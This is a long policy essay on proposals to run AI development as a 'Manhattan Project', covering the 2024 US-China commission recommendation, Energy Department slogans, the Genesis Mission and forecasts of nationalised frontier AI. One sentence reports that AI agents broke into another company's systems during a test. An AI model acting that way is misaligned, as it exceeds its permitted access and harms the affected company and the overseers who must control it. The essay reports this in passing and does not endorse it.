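On 19 November 2024, before the committees had defined AGI, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The USCC is a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The proposal was the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and it turned a loose comparison into a formal request for legislation.

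The report defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards. A system only as good as an ordinary accountant and an ordinary chemist might meet the first but would certainly fail the second, so Congress could not have known from the text what it was paying for. Early news coverage, such as MeriTalk's, quotes the Commission as writing "usurp" where its published summary now has "surpass".

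The recommendation has two operative parts. In the first, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, so a multiyear contract reduces a company's risk in building something expensive for the government. The Commission named no sum, deadline or agency.

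In the second part, Congress would direct the secretary of defence to give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under American defence production law, companies must fill rated government orders before commercial ones, and DX orders come before all others. The Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programmes, and in 2007 gave it to the armoured trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. The DX rating is the part of the proposal that most closely resembles the Manhattan Project. Within days of taking charge in September 1942, General Groves obtained the wartime equivalent, an AAA rating, which let him take scarce materials ahead of other military users.

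The policy writer Dean Ball, who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, described the possible effects in *Questions unasked and unanswered*. The government could not seize private property, but it would be first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold, existing chips in American data centres, and electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control power over anything officials considered necessary for AGI. The rating could also affect competition between AI companies. Groves was competing with tank and aircraft makers in 1942, whereas the main buyers of AI chips are AI companies, so a firm with a rated contract could move ahead of a rival without one. The Pentagon would therefore be helping to choose which laboratory won, although the Commission presented the rating as a way to help the country win.

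Ball also pointed out that the Commission had not said who would lead the project, whether the companies would have to merge, or who would choose between their technical approaches if they did. Nor had it said whether the companies' many foreign employees could work on the project or whether the public would be allowed to use the result. The government was meanwhile pursuing antitrust cases against some of the companies it would need. A two-paragraph recommendation can't settle all of this, but Ball complained that a report of nearly 800 pages did not raise any of it.

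### How it reached the top of the list

Ball suspected that some of the commissioners had added the idea late to test the reaction to it. The recommendation's prose did not match the rest of the report, and as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in it.

Michael Kuiken, one of the twelve commissioners and a former national security adviser to Schumer, later confirmed part of this. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he describes what he told his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table". The idea was also circulating by then, since Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted a government AGI project in a widely read essay in June 2024.

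Kuiken's colleagues knew about the proposal. All twelve members approved the report and voted separately on which ten of its 32 recommendations mattered most, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024), delivered at the report's release. The order of the ten also looks deliberate. It does not simply follow the chapters, since a biotechnology proposal from the same chapter comes fifth, behind measures on imports, taxes and export controls. The vote doesn't show how many commissioners wanted a Manhattan Project and how many merely accepted one in a long document they otherwise liked. Cleveland did not mention the proposal in her prepared remarks. She spoke about cheap Chinese parcels and, on technology, about export controls and investment reviews.

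Some readers thought the proposal had gone further than it had. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributes it to Congress in the title, though the article correctly describes it as advice that Congress had only received from a commission.

### The evidence for a Chinese race

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the defence software company, defended the proposal on the day of its release. Anna Tong of Reuters quotes him in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* as saying, "China is racing towards AGI". The rest of the recommendation depends on this claim, because the United States can lose a race to AGI only if China is also pursuing it.

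The report offers very little to support him. Its technology chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), finds that the United States leads in AI models, total computing power and, with its allies, advanced chips, and that China's success across the main parts of AI is mixed. It also says that China is pursuing many "government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, but an advanced model need not be an attempt at AGI. The chapter mentions Project 596, China's atomic bomb programme, but identifies no equivalent for AGI. China's published plans, which set targets for industrial output and AI adoption, don't show one either.

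The report also makes some elementary mistakes. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". These errors suggest that no AI specialist checked the text closely, but they don't show that the recommendation was wrong. The lack of evidence about the rival's intentions is a much more serious problem.

### The commissioners' defence

Kuiken's defence rested on uncertainty about China's progress. He told Axios that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how far China had got, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. DeepSeek's R1, released two weeks before the interview, seemed to support his view. In May 2025 The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain".

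This is a respectable argument, since the Americans who started the Manhattan Project could not safely wait for certainty about Germany either. But it is hard to say what would justify stopping if a lack of evidence is treated as a reason to hurry. R1 was also weak evidence of a secret drive for AGI, because it only caught up with a model OpenAI already had.

Kuiken also said at the report's release that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). The claim that the disadvantage would be perpetual needs defending, because the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. AGI could be different if the first system quickly designed better ones and its owner used them to keep everyone else behind. Kuiken may have had this in mind, but the Commission's report did not argue for it.

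Kuiken was least convincing on safety. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. The question was about a system that no government controls, so his answer did not address it, though most Americans would share his preference. He accepted that there were risks along the way and that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, added that the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to regulation and that he worried more about complacency about China.

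Schriver and Kuiken also described the project more clearly than the report had. Schriver expected the private sector to lead and wanted the government to change how it buys technology. Kuiken imagined contracts with AI companies, and said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had been "all contracts with industry". Contractors did much of the work on both, but the government owned the results, and Kuiken did not say who would own the AGI. Helberg's example of a useful partnership, in his interview with Reuters, was faster permits for data centres, which the companies already wanted. OpenAI had published its own plan the week before and was also asking for more government money.

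Kuiken put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. The upper figure is close to the cost of the original Manhattan Project in today's money, but it is about 4% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. The project would also have cost less in total than the Senate roadmap proposed spending every year on research and grand challenges. If a sum that small could change who reached AGI first, it would have to be because of the priority rating or because the money funded some kind of research that companies neglect.

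### The objection in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They wrote that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Only six weeks earlier, Wang had told Trump that America must win the "AI war".

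Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if the United States announced a project to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, China would have a strong reason to stop it. If the project succeeded, China would face permanent domination if the United States kept control of the AI, and might be destroyed along with everyone else if it didn't. China could spy on the developers, corrupt their training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres, which are too big to hide. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They believe that it roughly describes the existing situation and that governments should make it stable, partly by agreeing on what would provoke an attack. They object to an open bid for dominance, but they still want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and adopting AI in the military, and they want tighter security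 for chips and models.

Kuiken replied to people who feared an arms race that "there basically is one going on right now". He has a point, particularly against *Superintelligence Strategy*. OpenAI and its competitors were already trying to build superhuman AI in enormous, well-publicised data centres, and China had not bombed any of them. If the danger lies in the technology, a government contract adds little to it. But Beijing would learn from a declared national project that the American state meant to use the result to stay ahead, which it could not be sure of from a company's sales pitch.

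The threat of sabotage also has weaknesses. In nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates against an attack that everyone can see, but here it would have to attack first, as its rival approached a threshold that nobody has defined. The decisive advance might be an algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. Sabotage may also only delay the rival, because a company can keep copies of its models and train them again in another building. And bombing a data centre in Texas would mean war with a nuclear power, so the United States might not believe the threat.

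The nuclear record is mixed. American officials considered attacking China's bomb programme in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it, though China was far weaker than the United States. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly after 1945 by stealing what it could and building its own bomb, without attacking the United States. China would most probably respond to an American AGI project in the same way, with heavy espionage and an AGI project of its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are therefore more persuasive about escalation than about sabotage. Escalation is enough to damage the Commission's case, because the Commission had little evidence of the Chinese race it used to justify the project, and the project could start one.

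### What Congress did with it

Four weeks after the Commission reported, a House task force on AI led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its own long list of recommendations. The task force favoured passing AI laws in small steps and did not ask for a crash programme.

The budget law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data and start work on AI models for science and engineering. This funding fits the science meaning of "Manhattan Project" and equals 1.5% of Kuiken's lowest estimate. In December 2025 the annual defence act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI. Congress had thus ordered a study of the kind the Senate roadmap wanted, but no programme to build anything. By November 2026 it had neither created the Commission's project nor ordered a DX rating for AI. A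 secret programme is possible, since the original Manhattan Project was hidden from most of Congress, but it would not be the public commitment that the Commission requested.

The Commission itself turned to other priorities. The first item in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) is a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, which also comes first in ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission did ask for a national goal in quantum computing, "Quantum First" by 2030, whereas its AGI proposal had set no deadline. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC staff paper published in March, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but mainly argued that China could gain an advantage by using cheap open models throughout its factories and collecting the data they produce, even without the best chips. If that is right,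 a country could win the race to AGI and still fall behind in manufacturing.

Schriver and Kuiken, who had argued for the project, were chair and vice chair of the USCC when its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's summary of the report's 30 recommendations includes security checks on Chinese open models in sensitive uses and a rule that exports of advanced chips to China must not use up capacity that American companies need, but no AGI project. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Kuiken told Reuters in August that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation.

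In November 2026 other members of Congress used a different comparison in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They warned that American businesses were already relying on Chinese open models because the models were cheap and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared this to the way small American carriers kept buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE after the House Intelligence Committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to pay billions to remove the equipment. The first group of recommendations is called "Build the American Alternative", so the chairmen shared the Commission's wish to beat China. But Huawei won customers with low prices, and a secret laboratory would not help American companies compete on price.

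By then many legislators were more worried about American AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bipartisan bills. One from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another, from Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. These bills would give the government power to stop AI development, unlike a Manhattan Project in the capabilities sense, which would help it speed development up.

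Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), their bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Violations could in some cases bring up to twenty years in prison. In 2024 the Commission had asked Congress to fund the kind of system the bill would ban. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

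## Manhattan Project language in the Energy Department and the White House

Congress never funded the AGI project that its commission recommended in November 2024, but executive branch officials can call something a Manhattan Project without congressional approval. Donald Trump's allies were already using the name in the summer of 2024.

### The draft order of July 2024

The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) reported on a draft executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The newspaper had seen a copy but did not report what any of the projects would build. A series of Manhattan Projects sounds more like an ordinary list of defence programmes with extra urgency than like the original, in which Groves had one weapon to produce and could sacrifice almost anything to it. The draft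 used the slogan in its capabilities meaning, as the House task force had in 2020 when it wanted more AI in weapons.

The drafters also wanted an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and new "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure systems against foreign adversaries. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, Army security officers policed the contractors.

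It is not clear who wrote the document. An anonymous source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had been involved. The institute's spokeswoman said that the draft was not its official position and was one of thousands of policy ideas it had received. The Trump campaign sent a link to an old blog post disowning any policy that Trump or his authorised staff had not announced. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what Trump planned, though it is good evidence of how people around him talked about AI. The Post pointed out that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, which already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had ties to the Republican Party.

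Within days of his inauguration in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's AI order and signed a replacement directing officials to remove barriers to AI development. The new order adopted the draft's deregulation but left out its proposed Manhattan Projects.

### Chris Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

Chris Wright, the founder of a fracking company, revived the phrase after he became energy secretary on 3 February 2025. Three weeks later, outside Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos, he told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, he said it would be "equally harrowing" to finish second in AI, and that Los Alamos and its sister laboratories would have to work fast. He also called the original project a "moonshot", using the two names interchangeably.

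The next day, at a nuclear museum in Albuquerque, Wright said that a second Manhattan Project was coming. Grover (2025) reports that Wright expected AI to change medical research and weapons development, and that he linked its growth to the need for more electricity. In a newspaper article published that day, which the department republished in *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), he praised the wartime project as a "frantic, secret, patriotic effort".

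On 28 February he was at Oak Ridge with Greg Brockman of OpenAI and two Tennessee Republicans, Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2", he said, as quoted in WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. China had replaced Germany as the rival, and he warned that the United States would lose without bold moves and a great deal of construction. Much of what he and his companions promoted was nuclear power. WPLN notes that Kairos Power had started building an experimental reactor on the site of K-25, a plant that enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project.

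Wright was at Oak Ridge to open the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", in which scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying out frontier models on their research problems. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright promises victory in the global AI race, while Brockman talks of giving advanced technology to the country's top scientists. The capabilities meaning and the science meaning appeared together in this press release nine months before the White House combined them in an executive order.

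The Washington Times (2025) reported that in March Wright called AI "just an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" that turns electricity into intelligence. He added that he hated the term "AI arms race" because AI could advance drug discovery for all nations. He had used the term himself at Oak Ridge less than three weeks earlier. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward comparison for someone who dislikes talk of an arms race.

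In May the department posted on X that AI was the next Manhattan Project and that the United States would win. Wright also said in a video on X, "This is Manhattan Project 2", a line quoted in Daily Kos' *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*. On 15 July he posted that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". That day Trump was in Pittsburgh announcing $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy from 20 companies, including Google and Blackstone, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The sum was about three times the cost of the original Manhattan Project in today's money.

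Over five months Wright had applied the name "Manhattan Project" to weapons laboratories, medical research, power stations, reactors, data centres and competition with China. The congressional commission wanted the government to start a project, but Wright declared that one had already started. By July he was identifying it with the AI race itself, which private companies were running. On this view the government had little to build, and Wright did not need to name a budget, a goal or a director. At Oak Ridge he said that the government had to "help enable the industry to run fast and hard", which in practice meant more electricity and fewer rules.

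Wright's emphasis on electricity has a good basis in history. The Army chose Oak Ridge in 1942 partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, could supply the enormous amounts of electricity that uranium enrichment needed. Training AI models also takes enormous amounts, which politicians who picture only the physicists at Los Alamos tend to miss. But the wartime government ordered and paid for the plants that used the power, while Wright wanted to make it easier for companies to build their own.

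### Why the Energy Department uses the name

The Energy Department is a direct descendant of the Manhattan Project. In October 2024, before Wright took office, former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman recounted this history in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. The project became the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave way in 1974 to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Three years later, the new Department of Energy took over responsibility for nuclear weapons, which it still makes and maintains. The department also owns the laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) opens with a history of innovation that begins with the Manhattan Project.

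Poneman thinks the comparison between AI and fission "breaks down rather quickly", and he rejects simply copying the wartime model. He argues instead that some of the institutions the project left behind would be useful for AI, a more careful claim than Wright's and easier to defend. The department has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge, and people with long experience of running large scientific facilities under tight security. These are reasons to give it work on AI, but they do not show that AI resembles a bomb or that a crash programme would speed up its development.

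The department also has an institutional reason to like the phrase. Private companies build the frontier models and spend far more on computing than the national laboratories do, so officials could easily find themselves sidelined from the most important technology of the period. The phrase recalls a project in which their predecessors were central. It was also useful with Hagerty and Fleischmann, who both sit on the committees that decide federal spending. Fleischmann chaired the House panel that writes the department's budget.

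### The Genesis Mission and the science meaning

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order credits the wartime project with helping to found the Energy Department and its laboratories. The department would run the mission, and its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, would direct it.

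The order directed the department to build a shared platform from federal scientific data, the laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud services. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent might propose a new material, a robotic laboratory might make and test it, and the results would improve the next proposal. The department had sixty days to list at least twenty problems for the platform, in fields such as critical materials, biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors.

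This is the science meaning of the slogan, which Etzioni had proposed in 2018. The mission is to apply AI to research, and the order does not mention AGI. But the order still uses the capabilities meaning to justify the mission, opening with a reference to a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. Trump's officials had attached a phrase about beating China to a programme whose results, such as a better catalyst or a working fusion plant, would be valuable with or without a rival.

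Officials were also inconsistent about the precedent. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), Wright named Apollo alongside the Manhattan Project. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News the mission was the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project". Kratsios's claim is wrong about spending, but it may be right if he meant the number of existing institutions working together, since the department has 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

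#### What counts as success

The department's headline goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. The goal has a number and a deadline, as Mazzucato recommends, but no agreed measure. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) reports that Gil told a conference in November 2026 that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and he wanted to double what it gets for the money. Officials could measure papers, patents, new drugs or economic growth and reach very different answers. They would also have to separate the mission's effect from the effect of commercial AI tools that scientists are adopting anyway.

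Gil has given some narrower targets, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026): quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and a trained workforce of 100,000 scientists and engineers within ten years. Outsiders could check the first two reasonably well. The third is a long way off. In October the department announced a pilot fellowship for about 100 doctoral students, and all but the first $20 million of its planned $100 million depends on future decisions by Congress, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026).

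The Genesis Mission has so many targets that it could meet some and miss others, and nobody would be able to say whether it had succeeded as a whole. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) described the measures of progress as "myriad". At the November conference, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to name a single moonshot by which to judge the mission. Having no single goal is sensible for a research programme, because nobody knows which of hundreds of projects will succeed. But it is also where the comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo fails most plainly, since each of those had one result that everyone would recognise.

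#### Money

Trump's order committed no new money. In seven places it makes the work subject to available appropriations, which is legally normal because a president cannot spend money Congress has not provided. Roosevelt at first got around this limit with discretionary funds. Trump's officials began with the $150 million from the July 2025 budget law and money the Energy Department already had for research. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang 2025) reports that the department awarded $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, mostly at its own laboratories. The department then invited applications for another $293 million.

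By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies had promised $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Together that would be about a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. This comparison is generous to the mission, because agencies can commit funds they would have spent on research anyway, and the companies are contributing largely in kind, with computing time and access to their models.

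The White House asked Congress for a separate budget of $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Chessen and Martell's figure for a programme on the Manhattan Project's peak scale is $100 billion a year, about 200 times as much.

#### Control

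Groves told his contractors what to produce, whereas Gil's department asked researchers for ideas and received more than 5,000 proposals. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, the department's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. With the larger grants, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a computer simulation of its experimental reactor, a team in San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, and another in Seattle will design enzymes. MeriTalk reports that teams generally keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them.

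American science agencies normally work this way, and it suits research in which the people with the best ideas are spread across the country. The government has also left the companies in charge of the most powerful general models, which they lend to the mission. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* page describes plans for private developers to build data centres on the department's land. The chosen sites include Oak Ridge, where the government owned both the land and the factories in the 1940s.

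#### Secrecy and the rival

The order does require secure systems, compliance with classification rules and strict vetting of users, and part of the mission concerns the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons. Most of the rest of the mission is public. The day after the launch, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in the journal *Science* that researchers who use AI must make their data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. In July 2026 the department said in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) that the applications had come from all 50 states. Security and openness will sometimes conflict, for instance when a model trained on open chemistry data turns out to be useful for weapons.

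The two projects differ most in their dealings with Congress. Groves's officials turned away members who asked questions, while Gil gives members of Congress demonstrations and told FedScoop, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress." He has little choice, because he is asking for public money in peacetime.

The order names no rival country, though Wright had often named China. China also wants to use AI in research, one of the fields its AI Plus policy covers. But unlike the race the United States believed it was in with Germany, this one does not have a single winner. If a Chinese laboratory finds a better battery material first, Americans can still use it or improve on it. The order also provides for scientific cooperation with other countries.

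### Trump's letter and the report that answered it

Trump had already put the Manhattan Project first in a list of American achievements in a letter to Kratsios on 26 March 2025. He wrote that the project "fueled the atomic era", Apollo won the space race, and the internet led to a digital future. He modelled the letter on the one Roosevelt sent to Vannevar Bush in late 1944, which led to Bush's report *Science: The Endless Frontier*. Trump wanted to recapture the urgency of the last century, and he asked Kratsios how the United States could lead the world in technologies such as AI, revitalise research, and use science to improve the lives of all Americans.

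Roosevelt's letter is an odd model for a call to urgency, because in it he asked what should happen to science after the war, when programmes like the Manhattan Project would be over.

Kratsios replied in July 2026 with the White House's *Science A New Golden Age*. His covering letter mentions Apollo but not the Manhattan Project. The report's summary calls for "moonshot-scale missions" on issues of national importance and cites as precedents Apollo and the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read human DNA. These are better models for open research than a secret weapons project, especially the genome project, which had a clear end point and released its data to everyone.

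Kratsios's main priority was to favour individual scientists over established institutions, through quicker grants, longer grants and a rule that would let one reviewer champion an unusual proposal. His measure of success is whether researchers in ten years feel free to pursue questions they cannot pursue now. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was a crash programme that took physicists away from their own questions and set them to work on the government's. A country can pay for both kinds of science, but if the budget is fixed, spending more on national missions leaves less for research that scientists choose themselves.

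The report also explains why the state can no longer dominate research as it did in 1942. Companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. Kratsios concluded that federal money should serve a different purpose from private money. That conclusion is a more useful guide to AI policy than the Manhattan Project comparison.

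The vocabulary changed again in the autumn of 2026. By October the Energy Department was calling AI "Super Intelligence", a term also used in the names of that autumn's White House Accord and Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term for the research projects. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. The department's grants fund language models that suggest molecules for extracting rare-earth metals, which may be very valuable but are not superintelligence in that sense. The new name makes Genesis sound like the AGI project that the commission wanted in 2024, although the work has not changed.

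### The critics and the officials' case

The best-known attack on the department's language came before Genesis existed. Eric Ross wrote *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* for Common Dreams in response to the department's post about a new Manhattan Project. He regards the original project as a warning about what happens when a state conscripts science, because secrecy bred fear, officials suppressed the scientists' objections, and fear of Germany kept people working after the danger had largely passed. He wants an international effort to demilitarise technology. But he still uses the name himself, and ends by endorsing an idea from Daniel Ellsberg, the nuclear planner turned whistleblower, for a Manhattan Project to dismantle nuclear weapons.

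Ross's objection to Wright's use of the slogan is persuasive. Wright had celebrated a secret weapons programme and told the public that coming second in AI would be harrowing, a fear of the kind that makes it hard to stop. The objection applies less well to Genesis, where universities lead most of the first projects and many concern energy or basic physics. It still partly applies, because national security is one of the mission's three main areas and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile takes part. The same platform could serve a cancer researcher and a weapons designer, and the order lets officials decide how much of each kind of work it does.

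Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, makes a more practical case in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025). He argues that the bomb project solved a limited set of physical and engineering problems, while AI for science depends on constant improvement in data, algorithms and computing. He doubts that a central platform can direct innovation in so many places, and he calls the comparison little more than a "political rallying point". He is wrong to claim that Trump's order admits the United States has fallen behind China in science. He also overestimates how centralised the mission is, though he was writing before the department had chosen its projects. But within three weeks of the launch, he had identified the mission's weakest point, which was that the administration was also cutting federal research funding.

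American critics made the same complaint. Scientific American noted that the order came amid massive cuts to research grants. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, said Genesis should be one part of a larger federal research portfolio and could not replace the work of other agencies. This objection is hard to answer because AI models for science learn from experiments, and the ordinary grants that the administration wanted to reduce fund many of those experiments. Roosevelt's government, by contrast, added the Manhattan Project to a rapidly growing research effort.

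*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes an interview in which Gil denied reports that his office was diverting funds from other research to Genesis. Whether or not funds were diverted, the suspicion will last as long as the mission grows without much new money from Congress.

The officials' case for the programme is stronger than their slogan. They argue that the government has decades of scientific data, large instruments such as neutron sources and particle accelerators, and scientists who know how to use them, all of which AI companies lack. Gil told FedScoop that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard, but that a great deal of work is still needed before the data is ready for AI. A company has little reason to do this work if its competitors would share the benefit, so it is a good use of public funds even when private spending on AI is enormous.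 CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* calls the programme a "high-conviction bet" that AI can speed up research, but acknowledges that the administration's other actions have sent mixed signals to scientists.

Gil also seems to understand that comparing a programme to the Manhattan Project does not make it last. He told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that Congress needed to spend more on research and pass a bipartisan law to make Genesis permanent. A later president could cancel the order with a signature, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, well before the end of the ten-year goal. Britain's AI mission on cancer lasted less than three years under similar conditions. In late November 2026 Gil said that Genesis was "limited by funding", and Congress had until 11 December, when the government's temporary budget was due to expire, to decide how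 much it would get.

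## The forecast that frontier AI will become a government project

Some people predict a Manhattan Project for AI without advocating one. They expect the American government, and perhaps the Chinese government too, to take over or direct the development of the most advanced AI, whether or not anyone campaigns for it. Congress has so far ignored its commission's 2024 recommendation for such a project, but that is consistent with the forecast, because the people who make it expect officials to act late and in a hurry.

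The argument has four premises. First, advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive power over other states. Second, governments will notice this while the technology is still in development. Third, companies can't pay for the work, or protect it from foreign spies, on their own. Fourth, alarmed governments will want direct control, because contracts and rules would leave too many decisions to company executives. The third premise isn't strictly necessary, since a government might take over a rich and well-guarded company because it didn't trust the owners. But if companies can fund and protect the work on their own, the forecast depends almost entirely on the fourth premise.

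### What would count as a government project

Forecasters use the same words for arrangements that differ a great deal:

| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Who decides what to train and release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state | The state | American nuclear weapons since 1946 |
| Single merged project | The state, the companies or both | One joint management | A joint venture of all the leading AI companies |
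| Contractor model | Depends on the contract | The state sets requirements for what it buys | Boeing and Lockheed Martin |
| Soft nationalisation | The companies | The companies, within limits that the state keeps tightening | A state veto over who may use a model |
| Regulation | The companies | The companies, under general rules | Safety approval for new medicines |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it explains, and American history supports this. The federal government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 without owning them. The owners kept their shares, received guaranteed payments and got the railways back.

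The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for a government takeover of frontier AI. No company was making atomic bombs in 1942, so the government had nothing to seize. It built a new industry and then reserved that industry for itself by law. Private companies already have frontier AI, so a government that wanted to own it would have to take it from them.

### Levin and Maas's runway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the forecast in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a rapid leap to superintelligence, and he thought a powerful state might steal or seize projects abroad. His reason was that such a project could give whoever controlled it a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. This does not explain how officials would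 know that a project was close to the leap.

Levin and Maas proposed an answer in 2020. They observed that if the American government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no bomb by 1935. The basic science was immature, and nobody had divided the problem into parts such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosive charges, so officials would not have known what to buy.

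Levin and Maas explain this using a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical discoveries, each depending on the one before, so hiring thousands more researchers does little to speed it up. As the surface area grows, money buys more progress. AI had almost no surface area before Alan Turing wrote about machine intelligence in 1950. At the other extreme, all the scientific questions would be answered and people would only have to build the machine.

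The "runway" is the period in between, when the main theory exists and the remaining problems are clear enough for engineers to work on. A state on the runway could "sprint", spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project to finish within several years what would otherwise take more than a decade. Levin and Maas thought a government could do this without building a laboratory like Los Alamos, for example by secretly supporting private companies and spreading the work over many sites.

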